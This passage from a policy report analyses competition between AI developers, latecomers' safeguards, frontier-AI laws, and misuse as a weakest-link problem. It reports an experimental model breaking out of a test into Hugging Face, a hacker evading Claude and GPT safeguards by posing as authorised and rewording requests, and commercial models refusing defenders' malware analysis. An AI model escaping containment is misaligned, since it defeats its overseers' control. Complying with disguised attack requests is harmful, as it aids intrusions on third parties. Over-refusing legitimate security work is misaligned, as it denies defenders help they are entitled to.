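Safety therefore behaves like a normal good only below the cutoff. If risk depends only on how much firms spend on safety, then above the cutoff richer firms must spend less on it in total, not just a smaller share. That would make safety an inferior good, which is one that people buy less of as they get richer.

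Firms may race to build AGI even when they expect it to be bad for them, because dropping out alone would be worse. Suppose there are five equal firms, and whichever builds AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm would lose 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 100. Building AGI is then worth 40 − 60 = −20 to the winner. A firm that drops out while the others carry on expects to lose 60. If it stays in, it has a one-in-five chance of winning, and the winner's expected gain of 40 reduces its expected loss by 8, to 52. Every firm therefore stays in, although all five would be better off if nobody built AGI.

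Latecomers could push the industry over the cutoff just by joining it. But nobody knows where the cutoff is for real AI companies, so we can't use the model to tell which side they are on now. The model also covers only the case where all firms get richer together, not the case where one latecomer raises money and its rivals don't.

Other models differ on whether extra competitors increase the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players who are all at risk if an unsafe activity passes some unknown threshold. In this model, going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. All the players also take the same amount of risk, even if some want the prize more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than cutting corners and teams know only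 their own capability, because the winner is more likely to be a very capable team that didn't need to cut corners.

### Letting a rival go first

Being late can also make a developer safer, because it can watch what happens to the others. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product now or later. If a product turns out to be unsafe, its firm pays for part of the harm. A firm that waits can test its product privately, but the tests are imperfect. If its rival releases first, everyone finds out whether the rival's product is safe, which helps the waiting firm judge its own product because the two are likely to share flaws.

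Waiting puts a firm at a disadvantage because the first to release wins a larger share of the market. The first firm may keep that share because users' data helps it improve the product, or because customers find switching a nuisance.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is unsafe. A safe model would earn it $100 million if released at the same time as its rival's, or $60 million if released later. An unsafe one would cost it $300 million. If it releases now, it can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = $20 million. Suppose also that the two models have exactly the same flaws. The developer can then wait and release only if the rival's model proves safe, which is worth 0.8 × 60 = $48 million, so it waits. But if coming second would cut its earnings to $20 million, waiting would be worth only $16 million, and it would release at once.

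Choi and colleagues find that firms tend to release early when the danger is fairly low. When the danger is higher, each firm would like the other to go first, and fewer firms release early than would maximise their combined profits. When it is higher still, neither releases early. A firm may also release early only because it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a fear of missing out.

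Similar technology makes a rival's release more informative, which is a reason to wait. But it also makes it more likely that both products are safe, which is a reason to hurry, because a firm gains most from being first when both are safe.

A latecomer that publishes weights should benefit more from waiting than the firms in this model. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, which limits the damage from a mistake. A developer can't recall published weights, so finding problems before release is more valuable. However, the latecomer may draw the wrong conclusion from a leader's release. If an Anthropic model causes little harm behind filters and account checks, that doesn't show that an equally capable model would be harmless without them.

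Waiting also protects a firm only from its own mistakes. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up. In Tan's model of the race to AGI, a failure can do far more harm than losing the money invested. If the first developer's failure would ruin everyone, the second gains nothing by waiting.

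### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) estimates how much each incentive to race contributes. In the model, three identical labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

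When the three labs race, they spend half of it on this research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule set the same pace for all of them to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

Gan attributes the difference to two incentives. One is the contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. The other is that each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The two incentives reinforce each other, so how much the contest contributes depends on which one Gan removes first.

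| Share of the extra risk due to the contest | If racing has a 75% chance of catastrophe | If racing has a 25% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

On average, ignoring harm to others accounts for the remaining 35% or 56%. These figures illustrate a scenario and don't measure the real industry. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on this research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share.

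All three labs are level in Gan's calculations. The next table applies the same formulas to a lab that is ahead of or behind two level rivals. The last column shows how much arriving one month sooner raises that lab's expected payoff by improving its chance of winning the prize.

| Lab's position | Chance of the prize | Gain from arriving a month sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months behind | 8% | 1.3% |
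| 8 months behind | 22% | 2.3% |
| level | 33% | 2.5% |
| 8 months ahead | 48% | 2.3% |
| 24 months ahead | 75% | 1.3% |

By this calculation, a latecomer 8 months behind has slightly less reason to hurry than the leaders. Only a very large gap makes much difference, and it gives both sides less reason to hurry. This contradicts the idea that whoever is furthest behind takes the most risk.

### Do followers make the leaders less careful?

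AI company leaders have said publicly that their rivals limit how careful they can be. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models the problem behind it using two firms. When the danger is low compared with the profits from better technology, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. When the danger is high, each prefers to stop, but only if the other stops too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both eventually stop. If it takes them long enough to find out, they may race until disaster occurs.

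In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than a firm's full speed. Danger arises only when the most capable model exceeds the level that safety research can handle. In the more cautious equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader goes a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until its rival or safety research catches up. Once the firms are level, both pause unless they are already too far beyond the safe level.

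If the yearly risk while racing is constant, keeping pace with safety research is better for both firms when

yearly risk > (1 − g) × growth in profits

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, and the growth in profits is what both firms get when they race. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at 60% of full speed, slowing down pays when racing carries a risk above 4% a year. At moderate levels of risk, though, the firms may still race because each expects the other to.

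So a leader can stay cautious with a follower close behind if the danger is high enough for the follower to stop too. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't do this, because somebody has to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. They also assume the follower's racing is harmless while it remains behind, which isn't true of a latecomer that publishes a dangerous AI model with weak safeguards.

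Events in 2025 gave some direct evidence that latecomers put pressure on leading developers. After DeepSeek released R1 that January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company would bring some releases forward. In April, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to remain more protective than that rival. The clause means that a careless latecomer could in principle lower a leader's standards, but it isn't evidence that one has done so.

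The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Several leading developers weakened their promises to pause, as we would expect under competition. But in September Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The training delays that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly accepted in November also suggest that developers can still show some caution when rivals are chasing them.

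Most of the pressure on the leaders probably comes from one another. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where teams can see each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two teams matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are usually much closer to each other than to DeepSeek or Amazon, so a latecomer that moves from eight months behind to six may hardly affect them. That progress would matter more if one leader had pulled well ahead, or if the leaders agreed to slow down together and latecomers didn't join them.

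### Where racing and wealth predict different things

| Event | If wealth matters most | If racing matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A rich developer falls behind | it keeps its safeguards | it cuts them if it can still catch up |
| A latecomer gets richer but no closer to the frontier | it adds safeguards | it changes little, or spends the money on speed |
| A latecomer gets close to the frontier but stays poor | its safeguards stay weak | the leaders may also become less careful |
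| All developers get richer | risk falls | risk falls if there are few firms and rises if there are many |
| A rival is about to release a model | no effect | it hurries, or waits to see what happens |

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether falling behind makes a developer take more risk. xAI is rich but behind, so its failing safety grade fits better with pressure to catch up than with a lack of money. But MiniMax was also behind when it held back some of M4's abilities, which is hard to explain if latecomers always take more risk to catch up.

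The dates of safety tests and model releases would better separate the effect of racing from the effect of wealth. If racing matters, a developer would spend less time on safety testing when a rival has just released a strong model, even if its own finances hadn't changed. If wealth matters, testing would get longer after the developer raised a lot of money, whatever its position in the race. Outsiders can't yet make this comparison because few latecomers publish when their safety tests begin and end.

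## Will governments and customers make latecomers adopt safeguards?

Governments can require safety tests even from developers that are poor or in a hurry, and customers can refuse to buy unsafe models. As of December 2026, neither puts much pressure on latecomers to protect third parties. American state laws on catastrophic AI risks exempt smaller developers from most requirements, China's rules mainly concern political content, and customers mostly pay for safeguards that protect themselves.

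### Whom the laws leave out

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

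Large frontier developers have to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. A developer with less revenue but a model above the computing threshold only has to publish basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer whose models all stay below the computing threshold has none of these obligations.

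The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. It is stricter in places; for example, developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with such a law.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. Developers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

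| Law | Computing threshold | Revenue threshold for the main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations | $500 million | in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 operations | $500 million | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act (EU) | 10^25 operations, or designation | none | duties since August 2025, with fines available from August 2026 |

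Suppose a start-up with revenue of $300 million wants to match a leader's model from a year ago, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Better methods have since cut the computing needed to a third. Suppose also that the start-up can cut it by another factor of ten by training on a stronger model's answers.

| How the start-up trains its model | Operations | Duties in California and New York | Duties in the EU |
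|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's methods | 2 × 10^26 | basic report and incident reports | full |
| This year's methods | 6.7 × 10^25 | none | full |
| This year's methods and a stronger model's answers | 6.7 × 10^24 | none | lighter ones, unless the Commission designates the model |

Savings on this scale are plausible. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

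Rich latecomers have a harder time avoiding SB 53. The law counts affiliates' revenue, so Alibaba or Amazon couldn't escape the main duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. *SB 53 FAQs*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, named only two developers known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI and xAI. So the law reached at least one latecomer early on: xAI, a rich American company.

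The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B*, counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. The spending test could have covered some start-ups sooner, because a start-up with generous investors can spend $100 million on computing long before it earns the $500 million a year set by the revenue test. The first version also defined distillation, a term missing from the final definitions.

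A revenue threshold can also lead developers to adopt safeguards as they get richer, as the luxury-good idea predicts. If Z.ai's revenue keeps doubling every year from $105 million in 2025, it will pass $500 million in 2028. If its models are above the computing threshold by then, California's main duties will apply from January 2029. Z.ai would then start publishing risk assessments soon after it got rich, but the timing would be due to the law's revenue threshold.

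### Should small developers be exempt?

California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." This concern is reasonable because the fixed costs of testing are much harder for a small company to bear than for a leader. Rules that only the leaders can afford to follow would also protect them from competition. And a model that is no better than the models already available to everyone may add little danger.

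According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

The cost argument is weaker for companies above the computing threshold. *SB 53 FAQs* cites expert estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, which is too much for an early-stage start-up. A company that can pay for such a run can also afford to write a risk plan. The computing threshold would therefore exempt most start-ups even without a revenue test.

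A fixed computing threshold also exempts more capable models as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, 10^26 operations in 2028 will achieve what would have taken 9 × 10^26 in 2026. SB 53's findings say that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. A year after the governor signed SB 53, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyber exploits.

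Legislators could set the threshold by capability instead, as DeepSeek's release policy does, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it. The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department has to consider several things, including whether developers can tell early, preferably before training, that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. A computing threshold makes it easier for developers to tell early. For open-weight models, a capability threshold may be easier for outsiders to check, because they can test the weights themselves but have to take a foreign developer's word for how much computing it used.

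In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. This approach suits risks that come from how a company operates, such as poor security or careless internal use of its models. But if size were measured by revenue, the law would miss a small company that publishes a dangerous model.

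Extending California's AI laws to more latecomers would not by itself make their models safe. As Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A latecomer could comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak safety plan and following it.

That may change. In November 2026, California proposed mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. However, a shutdown order wouldn't reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

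Congress could also override the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would suspend state AI laws for three years. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since updated a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum. The effect on latecomers would depend largely on whether that minimum copies California's thresholds.

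### China regulates different harms

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required any company, including a start-up, to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion.

Under a 2024 technical standard, a developer prepares by writing at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything.

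The 31 risks don't include the ability to carry out a cyberattack, help make a biological weapon or escape human control. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so publishing weights for foreigners to download doesn't by itself trigger the tests.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) describes China's rules for AI services hosted in the country as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring, and says developers also build some political discipline into the weights. DeepSeek's R1 avoided many topics that the government censors, yet nearly all of CAISI's jailbreaks worked on it. Chinese start-ups paid for extensive tests and refusal training while they were small, because they couldn't legally launch without them, which is evidence against the idea that poor latecomers can't afford safeguards. They did less about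 dangers that the law didn't require them to test for.

### Will China restrict open weights?

By mid-2026, people in both countries were asking whether China would extend its control to published weights. In July, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a researcher on American and Chinese technology policy, who thought China might decide that open-weight models were too dangerous to release as their cyber and biological risks approached those of Anthropic's Mythos.

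At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." He then said that countries should strengthen their awareness of risk and keep AI secure and controllable, so Webster disagrees with observers who took the call for openness as a promise to keep publishing weights whatever the risk. Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

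The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, so it evidently judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open weights bring China prestige and put Chinese technology into products around the world. They also help developers that are short of chips, because users can run the models on their own hardware.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the Chinese government's mind. The best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the authorities already monitor the platforms people would use to organise. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it. Shortly before he wrote in August, American and British government testers had rated top Chinese models well behind the leaders in cyber skills. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since narrowed the gap. If Webster is right, the government now has more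 reason to act, and it could impose limits on rich and poor Chinese developers at the same time.

### Can a strict market change products elsewhere?

Latecomers might also adopt safeguards because of foreign laws. The political scientist David Vogel uses the term "California effect" for cases where producers meet a large market's strict rules and then apply the same standards elsewhere. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers that wanted to sell there had to build cleaner cars. Other states later adopted its limits. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's version the "Brussels effect."

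Both effects depend on whether the producer would lose too much by leaving the market, and whether one strict version is cheaper to make than several. Suppose it costs a developer $20 million a year to comply with European rules. If it makes $50 million a year from European customers, it will comply. If it gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe, it loses no income by staying out.

Releasing a model as a free download doesn't legally exempt it from safety rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define deploying a model to include making it available for copying. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. These rules are harder to enforce against a developer with no staff, property or paying customers in the jurisdiction.

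A developer can also exclude a market in its licence terms. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, presumably because of their rules. Tencent is one of the richest latecomers, so lack of money doesn't explain this choice. The model files are online, so the licences do little to stop people in these places from using them.

If foreign rules did reach developers of open-weight models, the effect could be unusually strong. Refusal training and data filtering come with every download, so a change made for Europe would spread worldwide. Developers can more easily limit filters on their own servers to one region.

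Latecomers also have more to lose abroad than they used to. New licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security, whose chairman published a joint report with the chairman of the Select Committee on China in November 2026. A developer that depends on such contracts has a reason to obey the laws that apply to its customers.

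Laws, like products, can spread from one place to another. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But New York copied California's exemption along with its duties. It also cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, close to California's. New York thus moved towards a weaker standard, unlike in Vogel's examples, where the stricter one spread.

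### A pact that few latecomers joined

The US government's main response to the safety failures of 2026 was voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. It calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Gan notes that it sets no penalties.

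| Developer | Position | Signed? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | frontier | yes |
| Meta, xAI | latecomers, American and rich | yes |
| Amazon | latecomer, American and rich | no |
| Mistral | latecomer, French | no |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax | latecomers, Chinese | no |

(The sixth signatory is the chipmaker Nvidia.)

Even if every signatory kept its word, the accord would not affect the most capable open-weight models. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. That is a good reason to want rules that also cover latecomers, but the leaders' safeguards are still useful because their best models can do things that the open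 ones can't.

### Why American companies choose Chinese models

The House chairmen spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance, and that no American open-weight model offered what the market wanted at a competitive price.

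Safety is not among these reasons. But the chairmen chose three companies that used Chinese models, so their findings don't show how many other companies rejected such models as unsafe. The chairmen had also given much the same reasons in a July letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), so the investigation may partly have confirmed what they expected.

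Usage figures support the same conclusion. According to Mozilla figures that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter probably attracts people who shop around on price, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some customers don't know which AI model is inside the product they are buying, so they can't pay extra for a safer model or avoid an unsafe one. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The chairmen found that this makes much of the use of Chinese models hard to track.

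### Which safety do buyers pay for?

What buyers will pay for depends largely on whom a safeguard protects.

| Safeguard | Whom it mainly protects | Buyer's likely attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data on the buyer's own servers | the buyer | wants it, and open weights make it possible |
| Reliable answers | the buyer | wants it |
| Resistance to hijacking | the buyer and its customers | wants it |
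| Refusing to build exploits | outsiders | indifferent, or annoyed if it blocks security work |
| Refusing questions about weapons | outsiders | mostly indifferent |

At the prices AISI used, 100,000 cyber tasks would cost $612,000 on GLM-5.2 and $1,517,000 on Claude Opus 4.6. A company that cares only about its own costs will choose GLM-5.2 unless it expects that choice to add at least $905,000 to its losses. If weak safeguards cost the company $300,000 and outsiders $10 million, it will still choose GLM-5.2, even though the total harm is more than 11 times the saving.

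Harm to outsiders has reportedly already happened. The chairmen's report describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks could not have prevented this by choosing a safer model for their own work.

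Refusals can drive legitimate buyers away. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions made them refuse to analyse some of the malicious code, so it switched to a Chinese open-weight model. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) similarly warns that American companies and cyber defenders may have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones. Leading developers could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders wider access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

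There is little direct evidence that buyers pay for safeguards that protect strangers. Anthropic ranks first in the safety index and earns a great deal, but it also has some of the most capable models, so we can't tell from its sales what customers would pay for safety alone. Anthropic also relaxed its data-retention rules when they annoyed customers.

Liability could give companies a reason to care about outsiders by making them pay for harm they cause. So far, American law provides only a weak incentive of this kind. New York's RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue under it and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of approved auditors, and Moses notes that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a developer's liability if someone later sues over harm from its AI. California has until May 2027 to publish the criteria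 for approving auditors.

An audit of this kind is worth more to a developer that expects to be sued in California. Amazon has offices, customers and plenty of money there, so a victim would have good reason to sue it. A Chinese start-up that only publishes weights is much harder to sue than an American company that builds a product on those weights. If courts held the American company responsible, it would have a reason to demand better-protected models from its suppliers, though people who download weights to commit crimes would have no such reason.

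## Which AI harms would fall as developers grow richer?

As AI developers get richer, they will probably reduce the harms that fall on their own customers. They have less reason to reduce harms to other people unless they are forced to. Pollution followed a similar pattern. Shafik (1994), in *Economic Development and Environmental Quality*, found little incentive to clean up where the harm fell on the poor or other countries.

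*Economic Growth, Carrying Capacity, and the Environment* (Arrow, Bolin and colleagues, 1995) adds that the evidence that pollution rises and then falls as incomes grow doesn't extend to waste that builds up over time. Victims also need to know the source of the harm, because a town can't put pressure on a factory if it doesn't know where the smoke comes from.

### Five harms and their closest pollutants

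| Harm | Who bears most of it | Noticed quickly? | Reversible? | Traceable to a developer? | Closest pollutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or false answers | users | often | mostly | yes | dirty drinking water |
| Leaks of customer data | customers | not always | partly | usually | smoke over the factory's own town |
| Help with cyberattacks | strangers | the attack often is, the AI's part in it isn't | partly | rarely, if the weights are public | sulphur that drifts across borders |
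| Help with biological weapons | strangers, possibly millions | not before an attack | no | rarely, if the weights are public | radioactive waste |
| Loss of control | possibly everyone, including the developer | perhaps not | perhaps not | usually, if the model runs on the developer's servers | carbon dioxide |

Unsafe water became rarer as countries got richer, without first becoming more common. Bad answers from AI may also become rarer as developers grow richer, since users who notice them complain or leave. However, users may not notice a false answer, because it can look exactly like a true one, whereas foul water often tastes bad.

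Data leaks resemble local smoke because they harm people close to the source, in this case the company's own customers, who can usually find out whom to blame. Unlike smoke, which clears soon after a factory stops producing it, leaked medical records cannot be made private again.

Acid rain is a poor comparison for AI-assisted cyberattacks, although both can cross borders. Sulphur from one country's power stations can fall as acid rain in another, and a Chinese model can help someone attack South Korean banks. But unlike sulphur, a cyberattack is aimed at a target. Software owners can also fix the flaws that attackers use, whereas there is no way to make a forest immune to acid.

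Radioactive waste stays dangerous for a very long time, and a single leak can do great damage. But governments can guard the waste at a few known sites, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights for almost nothing.

Carbon dioxide, like loss of control, threatens the whole world after a delay. But it builds up gradually from a vast number of sources, and scientists can measure it. A single uncontrolled AI system might cause a disaster, perhaps without much warning. The developer would also be among the victims, so it has a stronger motive for care than the owner of one coal plant has to protect the climate.

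Tracing misuse is much easier when a model stays on its developer's servers. Anthropic recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity in its study of misuse, while Z.ai cannot see what people do with downloaded copies of its models. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

### The least guarded model

Pollution and misuse differ most in how one developer's conduct combines with everyone else's. Suppose nine of ten equally polluting factories cut their emissions by 99% and the tenth cuts nothing. Total pollution still falls by 89.1%.

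If nine AI developers block 99% of dangerous requests and the tenth blocks none, the average block rate is again 89.1%, or (9 × 99% + 0%) / 10. But a person who wants help with an attack can choose which model to ask, and if they find the tenth developer's model, none of their requests will be blocked.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave economists a way to describe this. A public good is something that people benefit from whether or not they helped to provide it. If xᵢ is what person i contributes, a summed public good is the total of all the xᵢ, while a weakest-link good is only as large as the smallest of them:

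X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines how well everyone is protected. For example, if villagers build a sea wall in sections, water comes in at the lowest one. Protection against AI misuse is closer to this kind of good, whereas clean air depends mostly on the sum of everyone's contributions.

Hirshleifer's main result is that people usually underprovide weakest-link goods by much less, which sounds reassuring. People tend to provide too little of a public good when they can rely on others to provide it, but a villager can't rely on a neighbour's high wall to make up for a low one. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with real people, and the results strongly supported the theory.

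These villagers all live behind the wall, so they all suffer if it fails, but a developer whose model helps to attack foreign banks may lose very little. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when safety depends on whoever makes the least effort, the contributor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how safe everyone is.

Suppose x units of effort give an x/(1 + x) chance of preventing an attack, and each unit costs a developer $1 million. A leader that would lose $100 million from an attack would choose 9 units, for a 90% chance. A latecomer that would lose $4 million would choose 1 unit, for a 50% chance. If their models are equally useful to an attacker, the chance of preventing an attack is 50% for everyone, and the leader gains nothing by doing more than the latecomer. The two companies' combined losses and safety spending would be lowest if each chose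 about 6 units, for an 86% chance. Including the banks' losses would justify more effort.

In practice the leaders safeguard their models much more than the weakest latecomer does, partly because the leaders' models are more useful to attackers. If the best unguarded model has an ability of 70 and the leader's has 100, the leader's safeguards still keep attackers from using the extra 30.

A summed harm, which adds up across developers, falls substantially once most of them are rich enough to be careful. A weakest-link harm, which a single careless developer can cause, can stay high until the last capable developer is rich enough too. New and poorer developers can also keep joining as training gets cheaper. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. So even if every developer becomes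 more careful past some level of wealth, the risk to the world may not fall.

Varian also finds that making developers pay for every failure doesn't reliably solve a weakest-link problem. A court can do better by setting a standard of care and making only the developers who fall below it pay.

Real attackers don't always seek out the least guarded model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a not very skilled hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he was doing authorised security work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past these by rewording his requests. Google also found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. For routine hacking,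 the 99% in the example is therefore much too favourable to the leaders.

Other attackers do behave as the weakest-link argument predicts. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported, nine days after GLM-5.2's release, that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, but said that DeepSeek's were popular because they perform well and are easy to customise. The groups may also have had other reasons to attack more often.

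### No way to recall the weights

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can patch or withdraw it, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A developer that has published the weights can only release a better version and hope people switch, which criminals have no reason to do. People have already made thousands of versions of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

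*Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that we may realise a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused. A release can also weaken other companies' protections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying similar open-weight ones, without the monitoring they would face on the closed models.

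This is why "grow first, clean up later" is worse advice for a developer that publishes model weights than for a town with smoky factories. Suppose a poor developer publishes one unguarded model a year for three years, then gets rich and publishes only safe ones. Each unguarded model does 100 units of harm in its first year. The table shows total harm each year under three assumptions about what happens next.

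| Year | Harm stops after a year, like smoke | Harm halves every year | Harm never fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (last unguarded release) | 100 | 175 | 300 |
| 4 (first safe release) | 0 | 88 | 300 |
| 6 | 0 | 22 | 300 |

The developer's behaviour improves at the same time in all three columns. In the last one, its improvement only stops the harm from growing.

Carbon dioxide is close to the last column, because much of it stays in the air for centuries. Help with cyberattacks is probably closer to the middle column. An old model becomes less useful to attackers as companies fix the flaws it can find, and attackers move on to newer models anyway. Instructions for making a pathogen may stay useful for much longer, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can.

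### Does a trailing model add much risk?

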